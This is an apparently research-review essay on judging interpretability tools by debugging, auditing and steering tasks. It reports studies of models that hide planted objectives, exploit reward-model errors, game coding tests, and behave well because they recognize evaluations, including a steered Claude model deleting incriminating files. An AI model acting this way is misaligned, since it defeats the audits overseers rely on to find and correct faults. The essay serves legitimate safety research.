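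Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. Orgad and colleagues likewise want to judge work by its usefulness without requiring every project to be useful. Some researchers explore first and look for a task afterwards. In a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then tested whether steering along it makes a model harder to manipulate. They might have found nothing if they had started with a task.

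Researchers also disagree about whether benchmarks hinder the field. Olah and Jermyn, also of Anthropic, argue that it should explore freely while its goals are still unsettled. Potts is sympathetic, but worries that without benchmarks, ideas from prominent groups get attention regardless of merit, and an unknown group can't prove itself with a good score. He adds that his own group built a steering benchmark, AxBench, in a few months on a small budget, so a large company could easily replace its benchmarks as ideas change.

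The case for basic science is about which research to pursue, but it is a much weaker defense of a tool someone wants to use now, because that person can name the use and test the tool for it.

Results on today's models may also not carry over to later ones. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that a full understanding of neural networks is more likely to carry over. A programmer who knows why a fix works can better predict when it will break than one who changed settings until the program ran. Google DeepMind's team expects the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, and points out that if they aren't, much other research will be out of date too. Someone replying to Gao doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it has too much detail for a person to take in. Nobody can know whether results carry over until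 the later models exist, so evaluators should repeat their tests on each new generation.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises the concern that researchers will pursue task results instead of understanding. It distinguishes what researchers have learned about a model from whether they improved a chosen number. Studying a model's internals takes extra work that black-box methods avoid. If only the number counts, the projects that survive will be those that improved it, whether or not anyone learned anything.

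### Tasks that test understanding

This concern is reasonable, but a task can also test understanding directly if it requires a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose researchers believe that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. They can predict that the model will stop refusing if they remove that direction, and then check. Google DeepMind recommends predictions about behavior, which people can test without accepting the tool's own concepts. "Steering with this vector makes blackmail more common" is a better claim in this respect than "this latent represents awareness of being tested". Explanation utility, the gain in people's ability to predict a model, also measures understanding.

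Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation should meet three scientific standards. It should be falsifiable, so that a test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism, including on other kinds of text. And it should be predictive, so that people can use it to work out what the model will do in untested cases. They connect falsifiability with repairing known faults, reproducibility with detecting bad reasoning behind answers that look right, and prediction with foreseeing failures.

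One example shows why a claim needs testing on new cases. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man, and researchers find a neuron (a single entry of an activation) that causes this choice. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "man". The model is biased only if the neuron represents "doctor". Testing it on sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, would distinguish the two explanations.

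Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models and attention maps. Concept bottleneck models are networks that first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answers on those concepts. Attention maps show how much weight a model gives to each earlier word.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
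| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not experimental results, and each covers a wide range of work. A particular claim based on an SAE could still meet every standard if someone runs the necessary tests.

### What intrinsic measures are still good for

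An intrinsic score can rule out a bad tool before anyone spends time on a larger test. For example, if a language model writes nonsense when it runs on an SAE's reconstructions, there is no point testing whether the SAE helps engineers debug the model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) proposes starting with three basic requirements: the model must be accurate, including for important subgroups of cases; the interpretation must match how the model reaches its outputs; and the interpretation must be relevant to its audience.

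Intrinsic scores can also help explain why a tool fails at a task. If a tool doesn't help people find a fault, its developers can use these scores to check whether its descriptions are wrong or whether it misses much of what is in the activations. These problems need different fixes, and the task result alone might not show which one the tool has.

Gao defends a more ambitious use of intrinsic measures, which is to track progress towards full understanding. One test is to replace a model's activations with activations predicted from written explanations and see whether the model still performs as well. Gao reports that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. There has been progress on the weaker measures. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behavior contained over two dozen attention heads,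 each with 64 channels. Gao and colleagues later explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models they had trained to be easier to interpret.

Simpler circuits are an advance for anyone who wants to understand these models, but their simplicity doesn't show that they are useful for anything else. Geng and colleagues' results are also a reason for caution, because the circuit that matched the full model less well often got the better faithfulness score. Google DeepMind's team thinks even attempts at full understanding should be judged by what they achieve on tasks.

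### Debugging, auditing and monitoring

Three uses of interpretability tools make good candidates for a downstream task.

Debugging starts with a known fault, such as a wrong or harmful answer. The tool has to help people find the cause and fix it without damaging the model's other abilities. Evaluators can measure the tool's debugging utility, which is how much it increases the share of faults that people fix. The baselines are rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, and fine-tuning the model on corrected answers. Real faults are plentiful, but their causes often remain unknown, so evaluators may have to treat a successful repair as evidence that the diagnosis was right.

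In auditing, investigators want to find out whether a model has goals or behaviors that its developers are unaware of, so the tool has to help them think of possibilities they would not have considered and reject false leads. Evaluators can plant a behavior and count how often investigators find it in a fixed time, and how often they report something that isn't there. The baseline is the same investigators questioning the model without access to its internals. If Peng and colleagues are right about discovery, SAEs should be more useful for auditing than for the other two uses.

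Monitoring means watching a running system for a known condition, such as a request for help with building a weapon. The tool has to catch most cases, raise few enough false alarms for people to check, cost little per message, and keep working when users change how they write, but it doesn't have to explain anything. Evaluators can use thousands of labeled examples, so they can measure small differences between tools. Ordinary machine learning can use the same examples, so the baselines are strong. They include simple probes and language models that read the conversation. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier, because they can do that without understanding anything about the model. Google DeepMind's team, however, includes such probes in its broader program.

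## Debugging as the test: explaining and repairing a known fault

In a debugging test, people already know what a model does wrong but not why. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from existing tests may not hold in real debugging. It proposes a shared collection of models with planted bugs and decoy datasets, which contain a misleading clue that a model can learn instead of the real task.

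With a planted fault, the test has four steps:

1. Plant the fault and confirm that the model has it.
2. Show testers how the model behaves but not what causes the fault, and include some sound models (ones without the fault).
3. Count how often the testers name the right cause, and how often they report a fault in a sound model.
4. Have them repair the model, then measure how much of the fault remains and whether the model got worse at anything else.

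The size of a repair is easiest to judge as a share of the largest possible one:

share repaired = (score after repair − score before) / (score of a sound model − score before).

A tool can do well at diagnosis and badly at repair, or the reverse, so evaluators should report the two separately. Debugging utility, the gain in the share of errors that people fix, measures only repair.

### Planted faults in image classifiers

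Much of the early evidence is about attribution maps, which color the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and tested 15 ways of making these maps.

For the first fault, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on birds that always appeared against sky and dogs that always appeared against bamboo. When shown backgrounds without animals, it told sky from bamboo 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The maps revealed this. They closely matched maps made for the background alone, with the methods scoring 0.78 to 0.98 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The researchers also compared the maps with an ideal one that marked all of the background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods scored 0.44 to 0.70, but the two that had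 scored highest in the first comparison scored below 0.1. A method's score therefore depends heavily on which map the researchers treat as correct.

The maps helped less with the other faults. When 10% of the training pictures had the wrong label, the map for a mislabeled picture looked much like the map from a model that had learned the right label. When the researchers reset the upper layers of a trained network to random weights, several methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Some maps looked normal for pictures unlike anything in the model's training data.

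Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. For the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model with mislabeled training data. The maps may not explain this difference, because the testers mostly said they rejected the second model for its wrong predictions. The model that relied on backgrounds got medians of 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that its maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. Maps might matter more in a field where people can't check the predictions themselves.

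A follow-up came closer to real debugging by hiding the cause from some of the testers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays and dog pictures in which one class had an added clue, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to pictures of other classes made the model predict the clue's class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

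The maps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. On hand X-rays with a tag, one basic kind of map scored 0.65 for similarity to an ideal map of the tag when the model relied on the tag, and 0.56 when it didn't. On dog pictures, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the map matched the ideal slightly better when the model didn't use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model depends on it.

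An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on such pictures, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their numbers don't clearly support this. For three of the four kinds of map, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or only slightly better on their own scale, so the faulty model's maps did look different. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may detect unknown clues. But an engineer with only one model has no sound model to compare it with, so an experiment with people is the better test.

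In that experiment, 200 people rated models from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned some of them that a model might rely on a misleading clue. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
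| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people with both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names, so it suits someone who already suspects the cause. Even without a warning, maps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so Adebayo and colleagues are slightly too harsh in concluding that none of the methods works without one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and few companies would withdraw a model over a neutral rating.

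### Switching off latents in a classifier of professions

SHIFT, the method that Marks and colleagues tested on biographies of professors and nurses, goes on from diagnosis to repair. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can then succeed by recognizing gender.
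2. Calculate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's answers, and keep the ones that matter. There were 67.
3. Read texts on which each latent is most active, look at which words it makes more likely, and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession. The researchers judged that 55 latents did not. Some of them, for instance, promoted words associated with women.
4. Set those 55 latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
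5. If accuracy has suffered, train the classifier again on the same biased biographies, with the latents still off.

None of these steps needs a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. The researchers used such biographies only to score the result, on a set with equal numbers of all four groups. The original classifier got 61.9% of the professions right on this set, but only 24.4% in its worst group.

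*Sparse Feature Circuits* compares SHIFT with a concept bottleneck method, which relies on a list of named concepts. A later blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, tests the word-deletion baseline, which removes titles such as "Mr." as well as pronouns. The post also divides the 55 latents into the 10 that read the model's first layer, where each activation still represents a single word, and the other 45. The last column below gives the share repaired, calculated from the accuracy in the worst group.

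| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 64% |
| SHIFT, only the 45 other latents off | 84% | 58.5% | 51% |
| SHIFT, only the 10 single-word latents off | 85.6% | 72.3% | 71% |
| SHIFT, all 55 off | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 96% |
| Gendered words deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% | 96% |
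| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 100% |

Deleting words repaired as much of the fault as the full SHIFT procedure did. Most of SHIFT's effect came from 10 latents that could do little more than detect individual words, which suggests that SHIFT was mostly a complicated way of deleting words.

One weakness of the comparison is that the word-deletion result comes from a classifier that reads layer 1 of the language model, while SHIFT's classifier reads layer 4. At layer 4, deleting words gave an accuracy of only 86.5%. Someone with only the biased biographies would have had no easy way to find out that layer 1 was better.

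People's judgments of the latents were informative. Accuracy in the worst group was 76.0% for the latents people had chosen by reading, but 62.9% when the researchers instead used the balanced set's gender labels to choose the 55 latents that contributed most to detecting gender. However, the people who judged the latents had planted the fault themselves. The experiment therefore tests repair, and provides little evidence about whether someone who didn't suspect gender would have found the fault.

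Marks accepts that the word-deletion result weakens the demonstration, but still thinks interpretability could help where no data separates the right behavior from the wrong one. For example, a model might learn to give the answer it believes is correct, or the answer the human believes is correct. If people rate the answers, both habits earn the same reward, and deleting words won't separate them. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from such problems, and only about 35% from finding faults nobody anticipated.

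Someone replying to Marks doubts that such problems will come up often, because people could put their effort into making the missing data instead of into interpretability. The objection is strong for the example of nurses and professors, but weaker for the two kinds of answer, because making that data requires someone who knows the truth when the raters are wrong.

### Steering against prompts and simple vectors

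Besides setting a latent to zero, researchers can change a model by steering it. AxBench, the benchmark that supplied the steering scores in Wang and colleagues' correlation study, tests how well steering works compared with the alternatives.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts at a time from the published descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the training data also included 72 texts that didn't. Prompting and the basic SAE method used only the description, and the other methods could learn from the texts. One of these was difference-in-means, the simplest way to make a vector:

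v = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it).

Wu and colleagues measured how well each method detects a concept and how well it steers a model's output toward one. The detection score is the chance that a method scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it, so guessing gets 0.5. The steering score is a rating from 0 to 2 that combines how well the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The table shows averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

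| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
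| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered more than five times as well as the SAEs, and the gap was wider in the larger model. The SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means, which only subtracts one average from another.

The detection results are more favorable to SAEs than Wu and colleagues' summary, which calls them uncompetitive on both tasks. When the researchers chose a latent using the training texts rather than its description, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall had come from bad descriptions. The higher score is still barely better than that from counting words.

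Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but worse than SAEs at steering. A developer may be able to use a direction to find where a fault occurs but not to remove it, just as researchers could use causal tracing to locate a fact without learning where to edit it.

AxBench also measures one side effect of steering, the loss of instruction-following. With every method that adds a vector, this loss grew as the steering got stronger. A developer therefore has to compare methods at the same level of loss. Otherwise, a direction can look better only because it was added more strongly.

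More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs could do much better with better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and each tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as latents that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents, the scores for several sites were about as high as AxBench's scores for LoRA.

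Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because they kept the concepts that their latents matched best, while LoRA's scores come from AxBench's random selection. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, so theirs were probably easier. They didn't make a difference-in-means vector from the same tagged posts, which would have shown whether the SAE added anything once labels were available. Their result does show that a well-chosen latent can control the concept it is named after. But a developer who wants to correct a fault can't choose which concept the fault involves, and the SAE may have no good latent for that concept.

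### Steering against awareness of being tested

The best-known use of steering on a commercial model was to repair a test rather than the model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios where an AI agent could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody was keeping logs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, it said it seemed to be in a test. A model that behaves well because it recognizes tests may behave worse in real use.

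Anthropic's researchers looked for this awareness inside the model. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer, then compared the final model with a version from earlier in its training. On the test scenarios, a latent for fake or suspicious content was among those whose activity had increased most. They chose this latent, three others whose activity had increased, and six found in other ways, such as by checking which were active when the model mentioned a test. They also made four more vectors from pairs of prompts. One was the difference between the activations at the last tokens of "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." They then subtracted one vector at a time as the model worked through the scenarios.

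All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The model misbehaved in 8% to 9% of the scenarios with the most effective vectors, while with most of the others the rate was 1% to 5% or stayed at zero. Because there were only 100 scenarios, a measured rate of 8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%.

Awareness of being tested seems to explain part of the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, but not all of it. Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, subtracting a vector raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. These results support a weaker claim than the one made by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which concluded that the original tests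 had been measuring awareness of evaluation rather than alignment.

Google DeepMind's team also points out that SAEs did no better here than a vector from a single pair of prompts. In longer simulated conversations, an SAE latent and a prompt-pair vector both increased several kinds of bad behavior, so the two approaches look about equal. The prompt-pair vector takes far fewer resources to produce, although comparing SAE latents helped show how the model had changed during training.

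The 8% is hard to interpret because subtracting a vector may do more than remove awareness of being tested. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussion, which is unusual when a model misbehaves unprompted. Anthropic says subtracting the vector may have damaged the model's reasoning. The vector could also combine awareness of tests with ethical caution, so that subtracting it removes both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompts in each pair don't mention good or bad behavior, but can't rule it out.

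To check for general damage, the researchers subtracted the directions of ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the SAE directions they were testing. The model did not misbehave in any scenario, so a push of that size is not enough to cause misbehavior. But the vectors from pairs of prompts had other lengths, and one of them produced the file-deletion example. The researchers also set the strength by trial and error and excluded garbled answers, so subtler damage is still possible. It would help to test the steered model on ordinary reasoning problems and on harmful requests that don't look like tests. If it complied with more of those requests than the unsteered model, the vector probably made it less cautious.

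The latents' natural activity provides further evidence that doesn't depend on steering. Anthropic took 1,000 answers from the earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned a test, and checked whether the latents could predict which of the rest were misaligned. The latents did only slightly better than chance.

Steering is easier to assess when the behavior has been planted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model with a planted marker of evaluation awareness, so researchers can count how often the marker appears in its output. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on every dataset. Steering vectors were less effective. A plain statement is therefore the baseline for steering to beat, although it might not work on a model that has learned to recognize tests in ordinary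 training.

### From steering to a change in training

Steering helped Anthropic measure the problem, but a lasting repair would have to change how models are trained. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Sonnet 4.5's training had included prompts much like the test scenarios, and that Anthropic left such prompts out when training its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers steered Opus 4.5 against awareness of being tested, it mentioned tests less often, but its rate of misbehavior hardly changed.

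Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 depends less on thinking it is being tested in order to behave well. If so, the repair worked, even though Opus 4.5 remarked on being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. But the vectors may also have stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it less aware of them. Hua would trust the result more if steering had reduced the mentions to zero. A reply to Hua objects that even this could come from suppressing the model's tendency to talk about tests. It is also unclear whether the missing prompts were the only relevant change in training. Sonnet 4.5 said so often that it was being tested that Anthropic could have decided to drop the prompts without looking inside the model.

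Newer models still show awareness of being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could mostly be told apart from real use by its internal activity. The effects on its behavior had so far been modest.

In these cases, there is better evidence that a tool can change a model than that it can explain one. A repair can succeed for the wrong reason, so a diagnosis needs its own test. The strongest test is to remove the suspected cause from the training data, retrain the model with everything else unchanged, and see whether the fault disappears. This is practical for a small classifier but very expensive for a model like Opus 4.5. A cheaper test is to predict which abilities a repair should not affect, then check them. Shan and Mueller did this in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* by switching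 off SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B that contributed to stereotypes about race, gender and professions. The stereotypes weakened, but the model could still recognize the demographic group a name suggests. If the latents had simply stored the demographic information, that ability should have weakened too.

A correct diagnosis in a debugging test is weak evidence that a tool can find a fault nobody has noticed. Testers who know the symptom already know which outputs to examine, and Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that a hint about the cause can matter as much as the tool.

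## Auditing as the test: finding a hidden behaviour

Investigators auditing a model start without knowing what is wrong with it, or whether anything is, whereas people debugging a model already know the symptom. Researchers usually test auditing tools with an auditing game, in which one group plants a behavior in a model and another group tries to find it.

### A model with a hidden objective

Several later studies build on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues replayed it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and explain how the target model was made. It was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, programs that imitate human raters and grade a language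 model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 errors shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to notice odd answers, such as chocolate where it didn't belong, and also find the objective behind them.

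Three of the four human teams found the hidden behaviour, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But a game like this needs people who don't know the answer, so nobody can play the same one twice. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic therefore replaced the teams in July 2025 with investigator agents, language models that question the target and use tools on it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agents' success rate was 10% to 13% for single runs and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs.

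The interpretability tools may not deserve the credit for these successes. The 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents, so the SAE may have been a roundabout way to search the training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested ordinary search directly, agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of this replay, so when auditors have the training data, interpretability tools should be compared with ordinary search.

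### Fifty-six models and 13 sets of tools

One target model is too few to compare tools. AuditBench has 56, all made from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Every behavior appears in four models. Two learned it from documents that describe it, and two from example conversations that show it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to admit the behavior.

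The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target and change the target's general instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat alone and chat with each of 12 extra tools. They ran the agent 16 times on each target model in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

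Four of the tools are black-box:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer.
- User sampling makes the target write a user's message instead of an answer.
- Text completion makes the target continue a piece of plain text outside any conversation.
- Petri is a separate auditing program that holds many test conversations. The agent can read summaries of the 50 that looked most suspicious.

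The first three also come in a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them on the target and returns the results. The five white-box tools are SAEs, activation oracles (which describe activations in words), the logit lens (which converts an activation from a middle layer directly into next-token predictions), and two kinds of steering, one toward honesty and one toward confessing.

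| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Chance variation between runs would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.4 points, so the large differences are real for these 56 models. It is less certain that they would hold for other hidden behaviors, because the models cover only 14.

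The 58.0% success rate for text completion is an average of very different results. On models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. It must therefore have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. A model that has learned from documents about its own behavior will probably write similar documents when asked to continue a text, so this tool suits the half of the targets that were trained on documents.

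White-box tools helped most on document-trained models with the weaker training, the easiest group overall, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. They changed the rate by less than a percentage point on conversation-trained models with the weaker training, and lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups with the stronger training. The four groups are equal in size, so the average effect over all 56 models was close to zero.

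That average slightly understates how much most of the tools helped, because steering toward honesty lowered success by 13 points. The other four must have raised it by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and steering toward confession were the strongest, and each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviors in the easiest group. SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group.

SAEs did make a clear difference in one case. A document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when someone brought up specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. With an SAE, the agent saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. Activation oracles found it in 14 runs, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools found it in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model and 11 others to adjust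 their tools, so the example doesn't show how well the SAE works on a model that wasn't used to adjust it. Six of those 12 models are in the easiest group, and tuning may account for part of the white-box tools' gain there.

The researchers found that many models in the first set with the stronger training sometimes wrote the user's reply after their own. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The results above come from the corrected set.

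### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to run a full set of investigations every time they adjusted a tool, so they built two quicker tests, which they call static evaluations. In one, a language model reads a tool's output and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour without questioning the target. In the other, a language model that knows the hidden behaviour checks each piece of output for strong evidence of it. The second test's score is the share of targets for which at least 10% of the pieces contain such evidence.

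Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it is the same gap that researchers found between similarity benchmarks and tagging. The static tests are intrinsic, and the agent's success rate is extrinsic. This study measured both with the same tools and planted behaviors, so differences between collections of tools can't explain the gap. The researchers identified three causes by reading the agent's transcripts.

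The agent underused some good tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. For the behaviors that scaffolded text completion reliably exposed in document-trained models, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. It also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's answer with words the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding fixes this by supplying many varied inputs in one call. It doesn't change what the target can do, yet it raised success with text completion from about 35% to 58.0%.

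The agent also spent time on false leads, because steering toward honesty often made targets admit to faults they didn't have. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. The summaries raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for another, withholding information from users who might harm animals. A static test can't detect this kind of harm, because it doesn't measure what the agent would have found without the tool.

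Finally, the agent often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target wrote code that gave the expected answers to the tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behavior. Another target became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. The second static test misses this problem because its judge already knows the answer, which makes a clue much easier to recognize.

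The comparison between the two kinds of test isn't perfectly controlled. In the static tests, the SAE and the activation oracle read the target's activations on one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent got their output for 50 prompts. Some of the gap may come from this extra output. The paper's evidence also consists mostly of examples. A rank correlation between static scores and success rates across the 12 tools would show how far a developer can rely on the static tests.

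In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that judging auditing tools in isolation may be misleading, though they found static tests useful for choosing settings, such as how much of an SAE's output to filter out. The final version tested should include everything the investigator will see, because the same underlying method can be useless in one form and the best available in another.

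### Tools that describe activations in words

If an agent struggles to interpret a list of latents, a tool that writes sentences might suit it better. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In the design by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the question contains a placeholder token for each activation. The researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that place, scaled to the same length:

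h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The oracles were trained on about a million questions with known answers. The questions covered the instructions a model had been given, whether a text was positive or true, and which words came just before or after the activation.

These oracles did well when the researchers wrote the question. On models trained to play Taboo, they named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. They matched or beat every white-box method on all four auditing tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. But this was close to a static test, because the researchers already knew what kind of secret to ask about, while an agent investigating an unknown fault has to work out what to ask. The researchers also wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and kept the one that worked better on practice prompts.

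Oracles also invent details and give vague answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list both among the main faults of oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Their four changes to the training made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. Oracles are also difficult to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the text that the target was reading and answer from that, when an auditor could have read the text directly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence tends to be too high, which gives auditors a reason not to use it to decide which answers to trust.

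A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. One language model turns an activation h into a short text, a second turns the text back into an activation ĥ, and training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

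Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with the hidden objective, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator and an NLA trained on ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents that could not see the target's training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and read in the NLA's output that adding chocolate was a known reward-model bias.

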